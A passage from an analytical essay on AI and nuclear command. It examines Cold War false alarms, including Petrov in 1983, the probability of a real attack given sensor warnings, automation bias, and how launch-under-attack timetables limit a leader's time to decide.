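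Saltini and Pan acknowledge that governments may find they cannot calculate the risk with any confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable for humanity. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, but a government could also publish a tiny figure based on a generous guess about its own leader, which outsiders could hardly check, and treat it as proof of safety.

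The method looks more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for certifying either one. Saltini and Pan suggest that states could begin with the goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If new software doubles the number of false reports and changes nothing else, it doubles this part of the risk, and a government can reject it without knowing how likely a president is to launch. The comparison fails if the software also changes how people behave, for instance if officers trust it more than the old system and stop checking the sensor data. Governments can at least look for that effect by giving the same false alarm to some crews with the new software and others without it.

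## Warning systems and the limits of rules about targeting

The autonomous weapons talks concentrate on what the Red Cross calls the critical functions of a weapon, which are selecting a target and attacking it. Nuclear false alarms concern whether the other side has attacked at all, and people can have full control over both critical functions and still be wrong about that.

### Being wrong about the attack

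In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) blames too much trust in the ship's combat system and an overcomplicated display that made the plane seem to be descending towards the crew. The conventional framework does address this kind of mistake, because the crew attacked the object they had misidentified, and a rule that someone must understand and check the target would have applied to it.

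Suppose a president retaliates because a warning system has mistaken sunlight for five missiles. Even if lawyers had approved every target in the war plan and the president authorized every launch, the war would begin by mistake.

Most of the conventional measures do not fit warning systems. A warning satellite attacks nothing, so a cap on the number of attacks would not restrict it. Nobody can confine it to a small area that staff have checked beforehand, because it has to watch every place from which an enemy might fire. According to Puscas, a system that detects and classifies a target, then leaves the decision to a person, is not autonomous in itself. A missile-warning system that only informs people would not be autonomous either, however much AI it contained. The draft rules on understanding the software and guarding against automation bias would still make sense for it, but they are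 the least precise part of the framework.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At the end of the 1970s, American warning data went to NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two senators, explains that these posts also received data straight from the satellites and some of the radars. Their officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with this data.

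On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

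Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo that came with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by Odom, a White House aide. NORAD's staff understandably did not recognize the attack as false immediately, since it came from a test scenario. But within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. It took less than six minutes to settle the matter.

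By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. Both statements could be true if the crews received the warning but no order to act on it.

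The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing and lasted far longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) pieces together the timing from declassified documents that do not always agree. At about 2.25 a.m. a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, although NORAD apparently told SAC by phone that it saw no launches.

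The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Officers soon agreed that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the displays at different command posts did not match. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders. That led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

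Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC sent the crews to their bombers again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, but SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, the false numbers never appeared on NORAD's screen, which received its data by another route. NORAD's officers therefore could not see the numbers that callers were asking them to explain.

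Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machine and that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. They explained the threat assessment conference by saying that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. He suspects that the officers kept working through their checklists because no checklist allowed them to say that they didn't trust the display.

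In SAC's defence, bomber crews can switch their engines off after starting them. Brown told Carter that SAC had crews start their engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. That seems reasonable in calm conditions, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, thinks the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The second possibility was realistic, since four missiles that Soviet submarine crews fired in training in March 1980 had led to a separate threat assessment conference.

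In either November 1979 or June 1980, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by phone at three in the morning that more than 200 missiles were coming, then that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, while a chapter by John Borrie in SIPRI's *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates mentions an exercise tape, which fits November. But Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits June better, as do the repeated 2s in the missile counts. If the calls came in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over numbers that officers with access to the sensors already disbelieved.

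### What Petrov did

The best-known false alarm began just after midnight on 26 September 1983 in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the staff who monitored Oko, a new Soviet satellite warning system. Oko reported a launch from an American missile base, then four more. In less than five minutes, Petrov decided that the reports were false and told his superiors so.

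In the popular version, Petrov refused to pass on the alert and thereby prevented a nuclear war. Forden also writes that he refused. But according to Petrov's own account in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), the reports came so quickly that an alert had gone to the Soviet general staff automatically, before he could judge it. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, consider this possible, since the general staff seems to have been calling him for more information. A case study by the London think tank Chatham House leaves the question open.

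If the alert did reach the general staff automatically, Petrov's achievement was to tell them not to believe it. He had no power to launch anything. The general staff would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and nobody knows what he would have done about a warning of five missiles. Forden suggests that the leadership might in any case not have wanted to start a war on the evidence of one new system.

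Petrov spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, but he also gave reasons for doubting the warning. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and five missiles could do little damage. He had worked on the satellite system since the 1970s and considered it "raw". The ground radars showed nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because they could not detect missiles below the horizon. According to Chatham House, he was also suspicious because the computer gave its warning the highest possible reliability rating, which should not have been possible under the conditions that night. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

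Forden and colleagues think the satellite saw sunlight reflecting off high clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce such glare, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different direction. Petrov's superiors neither punished nor rewarded him. Investigators pressed him on why he had not written anything down, and he replied that he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

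The pledges of human control over "informing" a decision would cover a post like Petrov's, but an officer who saw the same screen and reported the attack as real would also have satisfied them.

### How much an alarm is worth

A simple calculation shows why Petrov was right to be sceptical. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives one serious false alarm per decade. These figures are assumptions, and the first is little more than a guess. In 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

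A second sensor that also detects 99 per cent of attacks and repeats only 1 in 1,000 of the first one's false alarms would confirm 98 of the real alarms and 10 of the false ones. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be about 91 per cent. Combining satellites with radar, as the United States does, has this benefit.

The benefit depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. Suppose the data from both pass through the same software, and 1 in 10 false alarms appears on both. The pair would confirm 98 real alarms but also 1,000 false ones, and the chance that a double alarm is real would drop to about 9 per cent. In general, if *a* is the yearly chance of attack, *d* the detection rate of each sensor, *f* the number of false alarms per year and *s* the share of them that appear on both sensors, the chance that a double alarm is real is *ad*² / (*ad*²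 + *fs*). In either case, a leader would hear that two systems had confirmed the attack, and would need to know *s* to tell whether the chance of a real attack was 91 per cent or 9 per cent.

If the second sensor detects nothing, that is also strong evidence that the alarm is false. If the sensors are independent, the second would miss about one of the 99 real attacks that the first detected, and would report nothing in 9,990 of the 10,000 false alarms. The chance of a real attack when the second sensor detects nothing is therefore about 1 in 10,000. The Americans relied on this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980, when their satellites and radars detected nothing.

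Petrov took the small number of missiles as evidence that the alarm was false. If 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms show so few, then among about 100 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, about one real alarm would match what he saw, compared with 5,000 false ones. This reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, because the test scenario that caused the false alarm showed a large attack of the kind officers expected.

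Serious false alarms actually happened more often than once a decade. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, none of them prompted by an attack. At that rate, and with the same chance of war, only about one conference in 2,700 would concern a real attack.

In a crisis, however, the same alarm is more likely to be real. If the chance of attack in a tense year rose to 1 in 10, a single alarm from the same sensors would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. The autumn of 1983 seemed to the Soviets to be such a time. Andropov feared a surprise attack, and Soviet pilots had just shot down a Korean airliner. Whoever interprets a warning has to estimate how likely war was before the alarm sounded, which a satellite cannot do.

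### Borrie's lessons

In his chapter for SIPRI, Borrie concludes from the cold war that both superpowers discovered real limits to what machines could do in nuclear command, and that these limits call for meaningful human control. Yet in 1985 the Soviet Union introduced Dead Hand, a last-resort system that would give a few officers in a bunker the power to launch, but only if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and could no longer reach the leaders. Lewis and Tertrais call this system Perimetr, a name Borrie reserves for the rockets that would broadcast the launch order.

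The Soviet government thought this would make war less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning. The argument is serious because real explosions are much harder to mistake than a flash of light. But Borrie doubts that the officers in the bunker would add much, because they would probably do what they had practised if their superiors had given permission and every condition on the checklist was met.

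His second conclusion is that automation can raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on its design and how well its operators and the adversary understand it. The third is that nuclear-armed states should study the automation in each other's warning and command systems, including through regular military contacts. The American alarms support this. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and react, starting a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

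Borrie compares a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the response after a decision, and both are already highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have so far kept for themselves. The bar gets shorter as algorithms move into assessment, and Borrie insists that the weights must not touch. The conventional framework would do little to keep them apart, because it regulates the response, where a weapon attacks, while AI is likely to spread from warning into assessment and toward decision.

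### Officers, screens and trust

Automation bias would weaken the officer's check on false alarms without changing who formally decides. If an officer rejects nine in ten false alarms and passes on 95 per cent of the real ones, the chance that an alarm from the single sensor in the calculation above is real rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent after the officer's review. If the officer accepts whatever the screen shows, the chance stays at 1 per cent, even though there is still a human in the loop.

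Borrie notes that automation bias has caused accidents in fields from aviation to medicine. Whether warning officers would behave like pilots or doctors is less certain, and June 1980 is not a clear example. The officers stopped believing the screen within minutes, but took further steps as if it might be right. They were already sceptical, so more scepticism would not have helped much. A different procedure would have helped, and SAC did adopt one. It had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

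Puscas examined the screens and controls people use to supervise autonomous weapons, and much of the study applies to warning officers. It found that people cannot stay alert for long while nothing happens, and do better with meaningful tasks than with prompts to check the screen. American officers had plenty of tasks in 1979 and 1980, when they held 3,703 routine conferences over 18 months, nearly seven a day, mostly about harmless things the sensors had picked up. The work was tedious, but it gave them constant practice in deciding that something was not an attack. Software that filtered out the harmless signals would remove most of that practice.

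The study also describes the "automation conundrum". The more reliable a system is, the less ready people are to take over when it fails. If a warning system went 30 years without a serious false alarm, its officers would have no experience of one and every reason to trust the system.

People can also trust a system too little. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled an attack that arrived just after a stream of nonsense. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese researcher Lu Chuanying, who expects opaque AI in nuclear control systems to make people doubt its output in an emergency. An officer therefore needs to know when to trust the system, and Puscas stresses that operators must build a good mental model of it before using it. Petrov had such a model because he knew the system's flaws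 from long experience.

The study also requires that operators be able to observe what their system is doing. NORAD did not meet this requirement in June 1980, when it had no display of its own outgoing messages. It added one afterwards. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon describes a simpler precaution, a phone line kept open between the command centres so that officers could tell each other at once if a display was false.

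The requirement that operators can direct or stop the system is harder to apply to warning systems. Someone supervising a loitering munition can call it off, but a warning officer can only persuade other people not to believe an alert that may already have reached them. In November 1979 the false warning of an attack went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

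The study's advice on training also does not cover a president, who may have had only one briefing on the warning system. Engineers could add displays that explain how the AI reached its conclusion. Puscas warns that such displays can weaken human control by making a system more complicated to use, and a leader with minutes to decide would have little use for them. They would help the officers more. Podvig imagines a case in which a polished assessment from an AI system replaces the random numbers of 1980. Phoning NORAD might not help then, because NORAD might not know how the system had produced the assessment.

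### Whether better AI would mean fewer false alarms

There is a good case that machine learning would reduce false alarms in missile warning, as its supporters hope. Vincent Boulanin, in another chapter of the SIPRI volume, thinks it could also give commanders more time to decide. There is plenty of data to train it on. Russia has collected decades of data on natural phenomena that resemble launches, and American satellites were already triggering more than a thousand routine evaluations a year in 1979.

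The history supports this up to a point. Forden examined four alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, the last when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. He argues that in three of them satellites reassured people by showing no sign of a massive attack, while in 1983 the satellites themselves caused the alarm. On this view, human judgment mostly worked because people had good machines to consult, and better machines would help them further.

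AI would probably have helped most where a sensor misread something real, such as the sunlight in 1983. In another case, on 3 October 1979, a radar in the western United States mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom, the White House aide, received the call at four in the morning and, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". A model trained on many such objects might have recognized the rocket body.

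The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, by contrast, came from errors in a computer display and in a message. The sensors were right both times, so a better classifier of missile launches would have made no difference. A simple rule that compared each display with the sensor data could have caught both errors without machine learning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an audit for Congress, found that the system fell short of what missile warning required because of poor management and unsuitable computers. Better maintenance and planning might have helped more than cleverer software.

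How a government installs the AI also matters. Suppose the AI cuts serious false alarms from one per decade to one per century, while the chance of attack and the detection rate stay the same. The table gives the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one.

| Serious false alarms | Sensors share 1 in 1,000 | Sensors share 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One per decade | 91% | 9% |
| One per century | 99% | 50% |

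If the sensors stay separate, AI is a clear improvement, and an alarm from both is almost certain to be real. But AI is attractive mainly because it can combine data from many sources into one assessment, which is likely to increase the share of errors that the sources have in common. A government that moved from the top left of the table to the bottom right would have a tenth as many false alarms overall, but ten times as many false alarms that both sensors appeared to confirm. Its officers would also have become used to a system that is almost never wrong.

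## Time limits on weapons and time to decide

A president who hears that two sensors have confirmed an attack has to ask someone to find out whether both made the same mistake, and that takes time. The time limit in the draft rules on autonomous weapons is a maximum, but a minimum would be more useful for a decision to fire nuclear missiles.

### What each kind of limit is for

The duration limit in the GGE on LAWS draft caps the time between a person's decision to use a weapon and its attack, so that what the person knew is still true when the weapon strikes. The commander of the radar-hunting munition knew the most about the area at launch, and less with each minute after that.

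A president's knowledge of a missile attack improves with time. Satellites detect hot exhaust within about a minute of launch. About ten minutes later, radars can confirm or contradict the satellite warning. After half an hour, whether nuclear explosions have occurred shows if the attack was real. In the earlier calculation, a report from a second, independent sensor changed the chance of a real attack from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent if it confirmed the warning, or almost zero if it contradicted it. A president who decides before the radar data arrive gives up the most useful evidence available.

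A maximum time between the decision and the strike would do little to prevent an attack based on a false alarm. On the most detailed public timetable, American missiles would strike Russia within about 45 minutes of the president's order, so even a one-hour limit would permit such an attack. The limit would rule out arrangements such as a British prime minister's letter that orders retaliation years in advance. But a president who has just been warned of an attack needs a rule that guarantees enough time before the decision to verify the warning, consult advisers and think about the consequences.

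### The timetable of a launch under attack

The pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from the option of launch under attack. American land-based missiles stand in fixed silos that an attack could destroy, so a president who wants to be sure of using them must fire them before the incoming warheads land. The US government prefers the term "launch under attack" to "launch on warning" because several independent sensors would have to detect the attack first. Su and colleagues call "launch under attack" misleading, since the missiles would be launched before any incoming warhead had exploded.

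The idea of firing missiles on warning of an attack is almost as old as the missiles. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the "best military answer" to Soviet submarines that might attack the silos. The option became part of the official war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) gives a timetable of what would happen after a Russian missile launch. Blair had been a launch officer, but the timetable is his expert estimate, not an official document. The last column below is an assessment of where AI could save time.

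| Minutes after launch | What happens | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Hardly |
| 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real | Yes |
| 4–9 | Staff reach the president and any advisers they can find | Hardly |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | Perhaps |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | It should not |
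| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves who is speaking, and the Pentagon sends it out | Yes |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | Perhaps |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | No |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States | No |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | Perhaps |
| 50–60 | American warheads strike Russia | No |

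The president has seven minutes to decide. The first warheads explode at minute 27. Warning and briefing take the first ten minutes, and sending the order and emptying the silos take the last ten. A president willing to launch only the first few missiles before the warheads explode could take up to five minutes longer, because the silos take that long to empty.

Other estimates of the president's time to decide differ. Jeffrey Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president two or three minutes at best, after officers have established that the attack is real. In a memoir, Ronald Reagan complained of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on the Congressional Research Service, gives less than ten minutes from the moment the president hears of the attack. Blair had also said ten at most, according to The Japan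 Times (2017). Larger figures usually include warning time as well, as does the estimate of 18 to 28 minutes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

All these estimates assume a flight of about half an hour. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019) gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. In Blair's account, the first silo missile leaves five minutes after the president's choice. To launch before warheads landed at minute 8, the president would have to choose by minute 3, before the warning teams had given their first assessment. The Federation of American Scientists gives one minute to send the order and as little as two to fire, which would allow a choice as late as minute 5 and leave one minute to find the president, explain the situation and get an answer.

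Against an attack that fast, launch under attack leaves no time for a decision in any ordinary sense. The fastest missiles would more likely be aimed at Washington or a bomber base near the coast than at silos far inland, so the silos might survive a little longer, but the president might be killed.

### Who would get the minutes that AI saves

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argues that AI could process warning data faster and leave leaders more time to decide. Judging from the table, the gain would be modest. Satellites can't detect a missile until its engines ignite, and radars can't detect it until it rises above the horizon. Sankaran expects only incremental improvements because the American system is already highly automated.

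Suppose AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, and the Pentagon sent out the order in one minute instead of two. The president would then have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The two minutes saved at the start would come before radar data was available, so they might help staff get more advisers on the line but would add no evidence from a second sensor. The minute saved at the end would move the deadline from minute 17 to minute 18, when the radar data should be available. That minute may be more useful than the other two to a president who wants to verify an attack.

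Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that leaders would gain any time. An AI system with a good test record can still be wrong about a particular alarm. It may also make errors that no human would make, and it may be unable to explain its conclusion. With so much at stake, people would have to check the output, and checking could use up the minutes saved. In the example, if officers needed three minutes to check an assessment that AI had produced two minutes sooner, the president would lose a minute.

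Their argument is strongest where AI replaces an assessment that officers understand. It is weaker if AI runs alongside the existing procedure, because officers already have to check alarms and could treat the AI's output as one more report. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) similarly worried more about uncheckable AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people can check without time pressure.

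Even if faster software saves time, the leader might not get more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues contrast a missile attack, where time is short whatever anyone does, with a shortage of time that commanders create themselves. Their example is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which gave officers more targets to approve but no more time to think. According to Israeli sources in the magazines +972 and Local Call, AI raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each.

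A missile warning does not come with a queue of further targets, so the extra minutes could not disappear in quite the same way. But commanders might prefer to use them to launch sooner, so that more of their missiles escaped the attack. Competition gives them a reason to want speed. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shorter decision time among the risks of AI, alongside misplaced trust and loss of skill. If a government wants its leader to have the extra minutes, it will probably have to write that into its procedures.

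Sankaran suggests a different use of AI, to look for reasons why an alarm might be false and present them to the people in charge. Engineers would train the system on past false alarms. There have been few serious ones, and the next may have a new cause, but the system could do some good without being very accurate. A correct warning that an alarm was false might prevent a war, while a mistaken one during a real attack would lose the president some time.

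### Calling off an attack

The operator of the radar-hunting munition could call off an attack until a few seconds before impact, as long as the radio link worked. Nobody can call off a nuclear ballistic missile in flight. The Federation of American Scientists states that, once fired, American missiles "cannot be disarmed or recalled".

The inability to stop a nuclear missile after launch is a choice as much as a technical limit. Safety officers can destroy test missiles that veer off course. Missiles on duty don't carry the device that makes this possible, and the usual explanation is that an enemy who learned the code could destroy a whole salvo. The designers of a loitering munition face a similar risk, but losing a few munitions to a hacker would harm a country much less than losing its nuclear deterrent.

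The last chance to stop a missile therefore comes before launch. In Blair's timetable, the first missile leaves its silo about five minutes after the president's choice, and submarines fire at least 15 minutes after the Pentagon sends the order. A second message might in theory arrive in time to stop them. But according to Lewis, new presidents learn at their nuclear briefing that they cannot cancel an order if the alarm turns out to be false.

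The crews could not easily stop a launch either. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse. This arrangement makes sense if the worry is that an attack might have killed some of the crews.

Bomber crews, unlike missiles, can turn back after they set off. Blair estimates that bombers based in the United States would need eight to 12 hours to start dropping bombs or firing cruise missiles. Of all American nuclear forces, bombers come closest to the conventional requirement that a person can still intervene after the weapon has set off. For missiles, a rule about interruption would have to apply to the minutes before launch, which is another reason to lengthen that period.

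### Ways to give a leader more time

Su and colleagues read the promise of "sufficient time" in the 2022 British–French–US paper as implying backup measures against accidental use and some restraint in adopting AI. However, the paper does not specify how much time is sufficient. A government could call seven minutes sufficient, and the United States could add that its president is always free to wait. The wording does not oblige any of the three governments to change its procedures.

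Giving up launch under attack would do much more, because it would remove the deadline at minute 17. If the alarm was false, that would be clear after half an hour without an explosion. If the attack was real, the president would know where the warheads had landed, and probably who had sent them, before choosing a response. Sankaran quotes the American strategist Fred Iklé, who called anyone promising a "totally reliable and safe" launch-on-warning posture a fool.

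A government that promises not to launch on warning still has missiles ready to fire, and a frightened president could break the promise. Lowering alert levels would make the weapons themselves slower to launch. If crews stored warheads away from missiles, for example, a launch would take hours or days to prepare. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends lower alert levels because they lengthen the time before launch and reduce the pressure to act on a warning. It also recommends reliable hotlines, which would let a leader use the extra time to ask the other side what is happening.

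The main drawback is that, in a crisis, each side might hurry to put its warheads back before the other did. If the two governments could not see each other's preparations, they might be more nervous than before. The danger is smaller if both have some weapons that can survive an attack, since neither would then gain much by finishing first.

About 20 Nobel laureates met about 60 nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. The declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control" and to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether using force is prudent. It also calls for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

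A year later, a larger meeting in Rome adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), which calls on nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. The declaration also proposes a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

The European Leadership Network considers the Chicago text more specific than the Rome text on human control and decision time. That seems right about control, since only the Chicago text includes the two-person rule. The Rome text is more useful on time because it identifies the postures that shorten it. Neither text gives a minimum decision time in minutes or hours.

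The two-person rule also depends on more time. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, even in exercises, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. If the second person had to agree within seven minutes, the government would need someone always within reach, and that person would have little chance to form an independent opinion.

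### Whether it is safe to wait

According to Su and colleagues, nuclear-armed states that have the option of launching on warning seem to be holding on to it more firmly. The deterrence case for the option is that an enemy who could destroy the silos before anyone fired might be tempted to try. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, or IDA, a research body that works for the US government, says that the president always has the option to wait, but that waiting could leave the country in a "graver situation". It sees three possible benefits in firing promptly:

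- discouraging an enemy that has already used nuclear weapons from using more
- destroying enemy nuclear forces before the enemy can use them
- using American forces before an attack destroys them or cuts them off from their commanders

The usual reply to the fear of losing the weapons is that an enemy who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from submarines at sea that it could not find. Blair's timetable supports this reply. Even if the president decides at minute 17, submarines do not start firing until minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Because the submarines would have to work after the attack had begun in any case, the president gives up much less by waiting than the phrase "use it or lose it" suggests.

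The reply also weakens the case for hitting enemy forces quickly. American warheads would reach Russian silos 50 to 60 minutes after the first Russian launch, and many of them would be empty by then. Russia might hold some missiles back, so a prompt strike could still prevent some damage, but that possible benefit has to outweigh the risk of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

The danger to commanders is harder to address. A surviving submarine is useless if nobody with authority is alive to give the order, or if the order cannot get through. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this reason, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. A government that wanted its leader to wait could spend more on such aircraft and make its rules of succession clearer. These measures would give the leader more time to decide, probably more than faster warning software could.

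AI might also weaken the case for relying on submarines. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warns that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could make submarines easier to find. The report proposes putting some land-based missiles on trucks. These would be harder to target, so a president would have less reason to fire them on warning. However, Chinese researchers worry that AI will help the United States find mobile launchers too. Nobody has shown that submarines will soon be easy to find, but a government that feared this would be unwilling to give up launch under attack.

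The Japan Times reported in 2017 on strategists who would solve the problem by scrapping land-based missiles, so that none could be lost while a president waited to decide. Supporters of the missiles answer that an enemy must use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos, which makes a small disarming attack impossible. That argument for keeping the silos holds even if the president never intends to launch from them on warning.

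### Where the pressure of time is weaker

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its own between submarines and aircraft. Neither has missiles in silos that it would need to launch before an attack destroyed them, so their leaders have less reason to decide within minutes. They could accept a long minimum decision time without weakening deterrence much, but it would also change less for them.

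China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but Su and colleagues report signs that both could be moving towards launch on warning. The evidence is indirect in both cases. The United States says China may be adopting the practice, and points to its new silos. A retired Chinese missile officer has said that China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons land. India now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to attach the warheads in advance, and some analysts see this as a step towards launching on warning.

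A leader considering first use may have days or weeks to decide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If an American president called a command centre when no attack was under way, officers could ask questions and bring in advisers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Requiring a wait of at least several hours before first use would hardly weaken deterrence against a surprise attack. The wait could restrain an impulsive leader, but it would not help with false alarms of a surprise attack.

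Pakistan's case shows that the time to decide can be short even without a plan to launch on warning. In May 2025 India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with supersonic BrahMos cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No procedure could fit consultation into 45 seconds, and AI could not extend that time much. To have more time, Pakistan's leaders would have had to let the missile land before deciding what it was.

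## Nuclear-armed drones and dual-capable weapons

The draft rules on autonomous weapons come closest to fitting nuclear weapons when a machine carries a nuclear warhead a long way on its own, or when a conventional drone attacks another country's nuclear forces. Russia is developing an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Ukraine has sent AI-guided drones against Russian bombers and warning radars.

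### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, in 2018. He said it could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and attack aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. In October 2025 he announced a successful test. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, quotes him as saying that a submarine launched the vehicle and that its nuclear power plant then ran "for a certain period of time". That description gives no distance and does not show whether Poseidon can navigate across an ocean.

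Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines meant to carry it, on 1 November 2025. According to Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*, the defence ministry said the submarine would use underwater weapons "including robotic systems of various types". Military bloggers reported that the submarine first put to sea on 17 August 2026, but Nilsen found no official confirmation.

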